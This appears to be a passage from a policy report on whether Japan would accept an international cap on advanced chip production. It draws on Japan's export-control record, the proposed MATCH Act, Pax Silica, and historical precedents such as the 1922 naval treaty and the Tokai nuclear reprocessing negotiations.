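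The Dutch still protected ASML for a while. In September 2023 the government issued licences that let the company keep shipping newly restricted machines until January 2024. Reports suggest that 21 immersion machines went to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. After American officials complained, the Dutch government revoked some of the licences in January 2024.

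Washington also acted on its own. In October 2023 it claimed authority over less accurate ASML machines going to advanced Chinese fabs, even if they contained almost no American parts. The Dutch adopted a matching rule in September 2024, and the American claim then lapsed for those machines. One US official told Dylan that the legal power behind such claims was a "pistol on the table". The former American officials interviewed had held back from using it mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

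The thresholds for these machines allow a direct comparison with Japan. A smaller overlay error means a more accurate machine.

| Date | Immersion machines covered | Direction of the change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Japan | All, whatever their overlay error | New control |
| September 2023, Netherlands | Overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less | New control |
| October 2023, United States | Error above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres, for advanced Chinese fabs | Extension to Dutch machines |
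| September 2024, Netherlands | Error of 2.4 nanometres or less | Tighter |
| September 2024, Japan | Error of 2.4 nanometres or less | Looser |

In the same month, Japan narrowed its rule and the Netherlands broadened its own to match the American figure. Tokyo was probably not trying to do the minimum, since its original rule was the broadest of the three. But that rule also put fewer sales at risk, because Nikon, the Japanese maker of these lithography machines, sold far fewer of them than ASML. METI justified the later change by the need for a level playing field, which suggests that Tokyo cares a good deal about matching its competitors' rules. For a cap, that would mean asking South Korea and Taiwan to accept the same limits as Japan.

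We can learn less about Tokyo from the interviews, because nobody seems to have published a similar set with Japanese officials. The Dutch government negotiated over one dominant company, while METI had to consider about ten, most of which could sell other machines to the same Chinese customers.

### The exemption of December 2024

Washington gave Japan special treatment in its next major rule. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended its controls on foreign goods made with American technology to cover chipmaking equipment going to certain Chinese buyers. Some machines fell under the rule if they contained a single American chip. Normally, controlled American parts must make up more than 25% of a foreign product's value before the law applies.

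Japan and the Netherlands were among 33 countries exempted from parts of the rule, according to *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for exporters. The department explained that these governments belonged to international control arrangements and could legally restrict important machines themselves. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempted. In practice, METI still decides whether Tokyo Electron may ship an affected machine from Japan to China. The exemption seems to depend on where the shipment starts, since the rule covers ASML machines re-exported from third countries. If the rule treats Japanese machines the same way, it partly fills the gap in Japanese law on resale abroad.

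Washington may have exempted Japan as a reward for passing the controls it wanted, but the full list of 33 countries can't have been a prize for joining in 2023, because most of them make little or no advanced chip equipment. The exemption also fits the view that Tokyo wanted to keep its own law, since it let METI keep judging each sale. Biden's officials held back out of regard for allies, so the exemption may be better evidence of their attitude than of Japan's, and a less patient administration could withdraw it.

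The exemption is a useful model for a cap because Washington let an ally apply roughly equivalent limits through its own licensing office. Tokyo would probably ask for the same arrangement under a treaty, with METI inspecting and licensing Japanese fabs. MIRI's draft would not allow this for equipment, because the Executive Council would have to approve each machine.

### The MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress would take away much of that discretion. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies a deadline to match American controls on China and several other countries. When legislators introduced the bill in April 2026, Tom's Hardware identified the Netherlands and Japan as its main targets.

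The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 36 votes to 8 that month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would establish the following process.

1. Within 90 days of enactment, American agencies list the machines that China and the other target countries cannot make well in quantity, and the factories there that produce advanced chips.
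2. Diplomats ask allied suppliers to restrict those machines for the whole of each target country. For the listed factories, allies would normally refuse licences for any relevant equipment and would also require licences for servicing.
3. After 240 days, the agencies either certify that every allied supplier has done this or name those that have not.
4. The Commerce Department extends American controls to equipment from the countries named. It could use any American content above zero to do so, and could remove exemptions such as Japan's.
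5. If an ally later adopts equivalent controls, Washington may lift its own. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules, even if it had only become more generous with licences.

Japan would have to change several things to comply with the bill. Its controls don't require a licence for a Japanese engineer to service a machine in China, and METI assesses sales case by case, with no presumption of refusal. The bill would accept different laws that had "the same practical effect", so Tokyo could keep its own statute, but it could no longer decide that a particular Chinese customer was harmless.

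The timetable could be tight as well. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall in late May 2027 under the Senate version, which allows 150 days, or in late August if the limit were 240 days. In 2023 METI took roughly 175 days after the meeting in Washington to bring controls into force, so it would have to work faster to meet the 150-day deadline.

The bill seemed stuck in October, but in early December Congress was trying to attach it to the annual defence bill before the holiday recess, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). The Dutch government objected. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden sided with the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according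 to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

No Japanese minister seems to have publicly supported or opposed the bill, even though Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same demands as ASML. According to Hamamoto, METI had not tightened its list of chipmaking equipment in 2026 as of early October.

Tokyo's silence on the bill is weak evidence, because it fits every explanation of Japan's 2023 export controls. A government that expected to give way would see no point in protesting. One that shared Washington's aim might be negotiating a compromise in private, as CSIS thinks Japan has done before. One that wanted to protect its sales could let the Dutch oppose the bill and take no risk itself. Tokyo also has less support than The Hague, which can turn to 26 other EU members.

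Tokyo might even prefer Washington to impose the rules. Dylan points out that the American claim over ASML's machines shielded the Dutch government from Chinese retaliation, because the Dutch could say they had no choice. Japan has reason to want the same excuse. In 2024, China threatened to retaliate if Japan tightened its chip controls (Fortune, 2024). *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China began demanding deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of a Japanese chipmaking chemical.

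In 2023 Japan had to choose whether to offend Washington or Beijing. If the two governments negotiated a cap together, Japan could sign without offending either, while refusing would offend both. That would remove the main diplomatic drawback of following Washington, and it is probably the best argument for expecting Tokyo to sign, although ministers would also notice that the two largest powers had settled the matter without them.

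### Pax Silica

Japan has been quicker to join American initiatives that promise more chips. In December 2025 it was one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica, a US-led effort to make the supply chains behind AI less dependent on China. The declaration is not binding, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*. By September 2026 the declaration had 24 signatories.

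In November 2026, days before a US–China summit, Japan and nine other countries signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes it as drafted with China in mind. The declaration covers materials, know-how and the means of making sensitive products as well as finished chips, according to an AI-written news summary, 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026).

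Signing these documents required little of Japan and served its own policy of finding safer suppliers. The Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, even while it was fighting the MATCH Act, so membership is poor evidence that a country will accept American instructions. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) claims only that countries like Japan join groups convened by Washington by default, because they have not built one of their own.

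That default could become harder to depart from. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters, that describes Pax Silica as a commitment and rules out membership of "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Nobody outside the department knows whether it will send the letter. If it did, and Washington opposed a cap, Japan would find it awkward to join one organised by Europe or the United Nations.

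If Washington wanted a cap, it could start with Pax Silica, where the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands already discuss the companies and materials that a cap would have to cover. Taiwan has been invited but has not signed. China is not a member, and because the group was built to reduce dependence on China, its purpose would have to change greatly before Beijing could join its members in limiting chips.

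Some analysts doubt that Japan is as closely aligned as this suggests. Chatham House, the London think tank, sees Japan's AI strategy as a hedge. Tokyo buys Nvidia chips and American cloud services but also funds Japanese-language models, so that it can change suppliers if it needs to. Chatham House recommends hedging for countries that face no immediate threat to their existence, a description that may understate the threat China poses to Japan. Its analysis also covers the use of AI, not export controls.

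Rapidus is part of the same hedge. Brookings includes it among the regional producers that Japan and its partners could support, where realistic, to make it harder for one supplier or government to halt their AI projects. As an example of that risk, it cites Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots, which plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors and will therefore depend on American permission. An American request to freeze Rapidus would give officials who think this way more reason to want it, though they would still need American technology to build it.

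### A rival's factories and Japan's own

The main weakness in using the 2023 controls to predict Japan's response to a cap is that they restrained Chinese factories and left Japan free to build. They may even have helped Japan by slowing companies that might one day compete with Rapidus and Kumamoto. A cap would restrain factories in Hokkaido and Kumamoto that the Japanese state has paid for, partly at China's request. Ministers who supported the controls on security grounds, to keep Japan and its allies ahead, could oppose a cap for the same reason.

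A cap would also be harder politically than the 2023 controls. METI made those controls by changing an ordinance, and the affected companies raised few objections in public. A treaty would need the Diet's approval, and members from Hokkaido and Kyushu would have to vote for limits on their own regions' largest projects.

In the 1980s, Tokyo accepted something close to a limit on chip production under American pressure, even though its chipmakers led the world and had much more to lose than Rapidus has now. Under the 1986 semiconductor agreement, Japan accepted minimum prices for its chip exports, and in early 1987 METI's predecessor pressed companies to cut memory production to raise prices. The United States still imposed tariffs that April, saying Japan had not complied with the agreement.

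But many people in Japan remember the agreement as a mistake. The reporter who questioned Nishimura in February 2023 said the agreement had crushed the industry and asked whether the new controls would do the same. Nishimura blamed the companies' own errors more, but agreed that the government had held back from supporting large investments partly because Washington disliked Japanese industrial policy. Rapidus is meant to correct that lack of support. A minister who gave up Rapidus at Washington's request would have to explain why the result would be better this time.

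Washington has also more recently extracted a pledge from Japan to invest roughly $550 billion in the United States, as Eiki Tagami of the Institute of Geoeconomics notes in discussing Trump's tariffs. That is more than 30 times the public money committed to Rapidus, though much of the pledge would take the form of loans and guarantees that Japan expects to recover. The pledge shows that Tokyo will pay heavily to protect its access to the American market, but it did not require Japan to give up an industry.

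On balance, the record fits a government that broadly shared Washington's aim in 2023, acted sooner because of American pressure and kept as much control over the details as it could. The first list was broad, which suggests that Japan did more than the minimum, while the later loosening and the lack of rules on servicing suggest that it was not simply obeying Washington. Tokyo would therefore probably join a cap that Washington strongly supported, after a long argument over definitions, equipment and room for newcomers. The evidence that Japan would accept a freeze at zero is much weaker.

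### Evidence that could settle the question

If the MATCH Act passes, METI's response will help show how much US pressure shapes Japan's export controls. Pressure would look decisive if METI adopted a general policy of refusing licences and added controls on servicing before the deadline, at a visible cost to Tokyo Electron. If METI wrote different rules with similar effects and defended its right to judge each sale, that would suggest the government shares Washington's aim but wants to keep its discretion. If it waited for Washington to impose controls while exporters shipped as much as they could, that would suggest the government is protecting Japanese companies' sales.

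A case in which Washington loosened its own rules would be better still, because pressure and shared aims would then point in opposite directions. The one partial example came after China restricted exports of rare earths, when the United States allowed conditional sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than those it had previously permitted. Japan has required licences for advanced AI chips since May 2025 and could have loosened its rules too, but it makes almost none of these chips, so its choice made almost no commercial difference. If Washington relaxed its controls on etching or deposition machines, Tokyo would have to decide whether to keep restricting products that its companies could sell.

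The unpublished understanding of January 2023 might show what Japan asked for in return for restricting exports. If Japanese negotiators sought promises about Rapidus, such as continued access to IBM's process, then Tokyo was already using export controls to bargain for the freedom to make chips at home. It would be unlikely to give up that freedom in a later deal without getting something of similar value.

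## How Japan behaved under earlier ceilings: warships and nuclear fuel

Japan has twice accepted stricter international limits than other countries in areas it considered vital to its security. In 1922 it agreed to keep a smaller battle fleet than the United States and Britain. In the 1970s it promised never to build nuclear weapons, which five other countries could keep, and soon afterwards it had to bargain with the United States for permission to start a plant that recovers plutonium. The terms Japan held out for are a rough guide to what it might want in exchange for accepting a cap on chip production.

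### 60% of the American fleet

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers scrap the battleships and battlecruisers they were building and start no more for ten years. These "capital ships" were the largest warships of the time. The plan set the fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 10:10:6.

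Japan's navy wanted a 10:10:7 ratio, which would give it 70% of American tonnage. The difference between 70% and 60% mattered because Japanese planners had gathered from intelligence reports that the US Navy thought it needed at least a three-to-two advantage to send its fleet across the Pacific, the historian Sadao Asada writes in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). If Japan had 70% of American tonnage, the American advantage would be 1.43 to 1, just short of the required 1.5. At 60%, it would be 1.67 to 1, comfortably above the requirement.

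Article IV of the treaty, as printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), set the ceilings at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. At 70% of the American ceiling, Japan would have had 367,500 tons. It gave up 52,500 tons, equal to one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

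Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, led the Japanese delegation and decided almost at once to accept Hughes's ratio. He had designed the building programme that the treaty would end, but had told a Diet committee in 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States. Without a treaty, the United States would have pulled further ahead. His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, disagreed. He thought American wealth made a large peacetime fleet necessary for Japan, because the United States could turn its industry to building warships once a war began.

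The minister still needed something to show the public at home. On 2 December he told Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that 60% would "rankle in the minds of the Japanese people" unless he could justify it. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936, contains the minutes. The minister asked for a halt to new fortifications in the Pacific, and he got most of what he wanted in Article XIX of the treaty, which barred new bases and stronger defences in Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and a list of Japanese islands that included Taiwan. The article did not cover Hawaii, which he had also named.

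Hughes gave up little with this concession, because he believed Congress would refuse to pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. It helped Japan a good deal, because an American fleet without a strong base nearby would have trouble fighting in Japanese waters. An American critic writing in April 1922 thought Japan had won a great victory and that the talk about the ratio had hidden it (Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) reproduces the article).

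It is less clear that Japan accepted 60% because of these concessions. A press report of 14 December, in Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*, described Japan's acceptance as unconditional, with a plea to keep the battleship Mutsu. If the minister had decided early, as Asada believes, the concessions mainly helped him defend the decision at home. A government that wanted to sign a chip agreement might need similar concessions to defend it in the Diet.

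### What the other powers received for Mutsu

Hughes's plan treated Mutsu as unfinished and would have scrapped it. Its official commissioning date is 24 October 1921, less than three weeks before the conference opened. On 2 December the navy minister gave the date as 30 November, but he pointed out that the ship had been practically complete for months and had steamed 500 miles under its own power.

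According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Hughes replied that if Japan kept Mutsu, the United States and Britain would have to build too. Balfour asked for two ships of a very large new design, and Hughes held him to 35,000 tons each. After several days of private meetings, mostly in Hughes's home, they reached the settlement shown in the table.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
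|---|---|---|---|
| New ships beyond Hughes's plan | Two already under construction, 32,600 tons each | Two not yet begun, up to 35,000 tons each | Mutsu, 33,800 tons |
| Older ships scrapped in exchange | Two | Four | One |
| Capital ships kept after these changes (tons) | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 |
| Ceiling once replacement began (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |

Japan therefore started with only 57% of American tonnage, though it could later build up to 60%. It kept Mutsu, which it had already paid for, but lost its equality in the newest battleships. Hughes's plan would have left the United States, Britain and Japan with one each. After the settlement, the United States and Britain had three each and Japan had two.

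Japan fought to keep the finished ship but, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*, also abandoned fourteen capital ships that were incomplete or only planned. Article IX softened the loss by letting each country convert two of its condemned hulls into aircraft carriers, and Japan completed Akagi and Kaga this way.

### From London to withdrawal

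Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio. The *Asahi Shimbun* attacked the delegates in December 1921 for not insisting on 70%, according to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Kanji thought a sovereign country was entitled to equality, so he saw 70% as already a concession. The cuts also affected careers. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one, and Asada notes that three of the young officers involved in the assassination of a prime minister in May 1932 came from the affected classes.

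Kato Tomosaburo died in August 1923, and nobody else in the navy had the authority to hold Kanji's followers back. They focused on cruisers and submarines, whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit. When the powers met in Geneva in 1927 to limit these too, Japan's delegates were ready to accept 65% in cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, which came to 68.7% overall. The navy's vice-minister in Tokyo rejected the plan because it fell short of 70%. The conference then broke up over a dispute between Britain and the United States.

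At the 1930 London conference, Japan came closer to the 70% ratio it wanted. It accepted 60% of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Japan's total was 367,050 tons against 526,200 for the United States, or 69.75%. The shortfall from 70% was about 1,300 tons, less than a single large destroyer. The treaty's first article, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936.

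The London treaty still provoked a revolt. Heavy cruisers mattered most to the navy's planners, and the government had signed over the objections of Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff. Opponents said the cabinet had usurped the emperor's command of the armed forces. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who died the next year. According to *Return to great power competition*, the navy had tried to steer public opinion through friendly journalists since the Washington conference, but lost control of the debate after the London treaty and the army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931.

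In 1934 Japan's navy demanded a common upper limit, a single ceiling up to which every major power could build. Washington and London refused because Japan could then have matched the American fleet in the Pacific, while the United States also had an Atlantic coast to defend. That December Japan gave notice that it would end the 1922 treaty. Under Article XXIII, notice from one country ended the treaty for everyone after two years. In January 1936 Japan walked out of the conference negotiating a replacement. That autumn, American officials declined a British suggestion to renew the ban on Pacific fortifications, because the United States had agreed to the ban as part of a general settlement that Japan had now rejected.

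*The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces the collapse of the naval treaty system to the struggle between naval staff officers and the ministry's leaders. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) argues that the navy acted rationally, as an armed service that thought the limits endangered the country. It argues that the government should have overruled the navy, but flaws in civil-military relations since the late nineteenth century had given the navy too much power. On either account, Japan left largely because of a domestic arrangement that no longer exists. Even so, Japan's inferior ratio gave the treaty's opponents a grievance that anybody could understand, and they used it for more than a decade.

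### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also set a cutoff date, recognising as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Japan had no bomb programme, but it had the industry to start one, and some politicians in its governing party disliked giving up the option while China kept its weapons.

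Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. Much of the delay concerned civil nuclear power. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the Japanese government wanted assurance that inspections would not undermine that right. The European Community had its own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was prepared to rely partly on Euratom's work, so Japanese companies feared that IAEA inspectors would examine their plants more closely than those of their West German competitors. Before ratifying, Japan obtained terms for its own inspection system comparable to Euratom's.

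Japan therefore accepted inequality with the five nuclear powers but insisted on equality with Western Europe. A chip cap would again raise the question of which countries Japan should be compared with. Japan might tolerate a smaller allowance than the United States or Taiwan, which already make advanced chips in far greater numbers or have far more of the companies that design them. An allowance smaller than Germany's would be harder to explain, since both countries are trying to attract new fabs.

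### Starting the Tokai plant

Less than a year after ratifying the treaty, Japan learned that its rights to civilian nuclear technology depended in practice on American approval. It had nearly finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai, northeast of Tokyo. Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium, which can be used in new fuel or in a bomb. Japan imported almost all its energy and hoped to reuse plutonium as fuel for decades. Under a 1968 agreement, it needed American consent to reprocess fuel of American origin, and it had assumed that consent would be a formality, according to *Nuclear Security Deficiency* (Ota, 2017).

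India had used plutonium from a civil programme for a nuclear test in 1974, and President Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 wanting to discourage reprocessing everywhere. Tetsuya Endo, a former Japanese diplomat, told Ota that the request to hold back Tokai felt like a "national crisis".

*Changing Japan–U.S. Relationship in the 1970s and Nuclear Power Development* (Takeda, 2010) divides the negotiation into three rounds. In April 1977 the Americans firmly opposed starting the plant. In June they suggested changing its process so that it would never produce pure plutonium, and a joint team of experts spent two weeks in Japan studying the alternatives. Washington eventually gave up on all the technical fixes. In the third round, which began at the end of August, it let the plant start without modification.

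Carter had several reasons to give way. Western European governments also opposed the new policy, and Japan was the only close ally that supported its general framework. Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador, warned that stopping the plant would damage relations, and Carter changed course after hearing from him, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003).

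Japan made concessions on nearly everything except the Tokai plant itself. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance*, Carter told the negotiators to ask Japan to agree publicly that reusing plutonium in ordinary reactors was premature, support an international study of the fuel cycle, open Tokai to continuous inspection and postpone any major step towards a second plant, which would handle 1,500 tons. He also wanted a large experiment with coprocessing, which keeps the plutonium mixed with uranium. Japan instead offered to delay building the facility that would convert plutonium into a form suitable for fuel, if both sides put off a decision on coprocessing for two years, according to US Embassy Tokyo's *Significance of the Japanese Offer to Delay Construction* (1977).

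For an initial two years under the final deal, Tokai could process up to 99 tons of used fuel and Japan would store the plutonium, according to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*. The plant was designed for about 210 tons a year, so the allowance was roughly a quarter of its capacity over that period. The plant ran under close inspection.

The limits then loosened in steps. The State Department's 1980 briefing paper *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility* said that the talks had strained relations and become "highly emotional in Japan", and that the two governments had extended the deal to April 1981. In January 1981 Washington allowed another 50 tons in return for a promise not to move towards a new plant before June, according to the State Department's *Tokai-Mura Negotiations Text of Notes* (1981). That October the Reagan administration relaxed its control further,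 although Senator John Glenn opposed making an exception for Japan (National Security Archive's *US-Japan Negotiations over Reprocessing, Plutonium Use* (2019)).

A new agreement took effect in 1988 and gave Japan 30 years of advance consent to reprocess spent fuel. Ota reports that the Pentagon had hesitated because South Korea might ask for the same right. Japan later held about 48 tons of separated plutonium, according to the National Security Archive's *Japan's Plutonium Overhang*.

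According to Takeda, the Europeans frustrated Carter's policy by refusing to cooperate, while Japan achieved much the same result by supporting the policy and asking for an exception. If Tokyo treated a chip cap the same way, it would sign early and spend the following years enlarging its allowance.

### What the bargains have in common

In both negotiations Japan kept an asset that was finished or nearly so and made concessions on those it had only planned. It saved Mutsu and cancelled fourteen other ships, and it started Tokai and postponed the larger plant. One would expect any government to do this, because scrapping something already built is a conspicuous waste of money. Mutsu and Tokai were also ready to use, so keeping them would bring an immediate benefit.

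The limits Japan accepted were also temporary or open to review. The naval treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, the first Tokai deal covered two years, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. A chip cap that was indefinite or lasted decades would lack this attraction.

The record gives less support to the idea that Japan requires equal treatment. Japan received it from the IAEA but never under the naval treaties, which it signed anyway. This suggests that unequal terms do not stop Japan from signing an agreement, but may make the agreement harder to keep. Only the nuclear case involved a right to continue civil work.

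Warships are an imperfect analogy for chips. A government buys warships for itself and saves money when it stops, whereas chips earn money, other industries depend on them, and private companies own most of the factories that make them. Kato Tomosaburo could argue that a naval race would ruin Japan financially, but a minister could make the same argument about Rapidus only after deciding that it was likely to fail.

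Nuclear fuel is closer to chips than warships are, since it supports a civil industry and can also serve a military purpose. Japan depended on American consent, much as Rapidus now depends on American technology. But at Tokai, Japan had to persuade only the United States, an ally whose ambassador took Japan's side. Under MIRI's draft, China would also have to approve the machines for Rapidus, and it would have little reason to make an exception for Japan.

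The governments also differ, since imperial Japan had an armed service that could defy the cabinet, whereas a modern cabinet controls METI. But Prime Minister Hara's reasoning in 1921 may still be relevant. He chose Kato Tomosaburo to lead the delegation because he thought only a respected admiral could restrain the navy. The officials and executives who built up Rapidus could probably make a chip agreement easier to pass by defending it themselves.

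Two cases are too few to show how Japan usually responds to ceilings, especially since Japan signed both agreements. Whaling, which involves a commercial product, is a less encouraging example. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set commercial catches at zero. Japan objected, withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, and kept catching whales under permits for scientific research. In 2019 it left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. American pressure got Japan to comply formally with the zero limit, but not to give up the industry.

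### A Mutsu or a Tokai for chips

The closest equivalent to Mutsu would be Rapidus's first production line at Chitose, and the comparison would be stronger in 2028 than in 2026. Kato Tomosaburo could point to a ship that had already gone to sea, but Rapidus has only a pilot line, so other governments could fairly treat its fab as unfinished. A shipment to a paying customer or a published yield would be evidence that the fab was finished, as the 500-mile voyage was for Mutsu. Japan would therefore have a reason to delay negotiations, or to announce as early as it plausibly could that production had begun.

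By the same logic, Rapidus's planned 1.4-nanometre fab resembles the cancelled ships, and so does TSMC's second Kumamoto fab, at least until its machines arrive in 2028. If Japan followed its earlier practice, it would bargain hardest for the Chitose line and be more willing to postpone the other two. But officials who cared mainly about the supply of chips might give Kumamoto priority.

An exemption for Japan could also lead to larger exemptions for others. The United States and Britain received 135,200 tons of new battleships in response to the exemption for Japan's 33,800-ton Mutsu, or four tons for every Japanese ton. If established chipmakers demanded the same ratio, an allowance of 6,000 wafers a month for Rapidus would lead to 24,000 more elsewhere. The total of 30,000 would equal about 8% of the world's output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers at the end of 2025. Allowing Rapidus's full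 plan of 25,000 would bring the total to 125,000, or about 35% of that output.

One negotiation is no basis for a forecast, but chip negotiators could copy the way this one limited the growth in tonnage. The Americans and British scrapped 131,500 tons of older ships in exchange for their new ones, so their combined tonnage barely rose. In a chip agreement, TSMC or Samsung could close old lines in return for permission to open new ones. This would work only if the treaty measured computing power as well as wafers, because a new line can make much more capable chips from the same number of wafers.

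A deal modelled on Tokai would be smaller and more flexible. Rapidus could start at a fraction of its planned output for two or three years, with inspectors in the fab. Meanwhile, Japan would postpone the next factory and the members would review the limit. This arrangement would let the engineers learn and give ministers a working plant to show for the money, but the state would have to cover the cost of running the fab below capacity. Other governments would have to consider that a 30-year permission replaced the two-year, 99-ton allowance of 1977 within eleven years.
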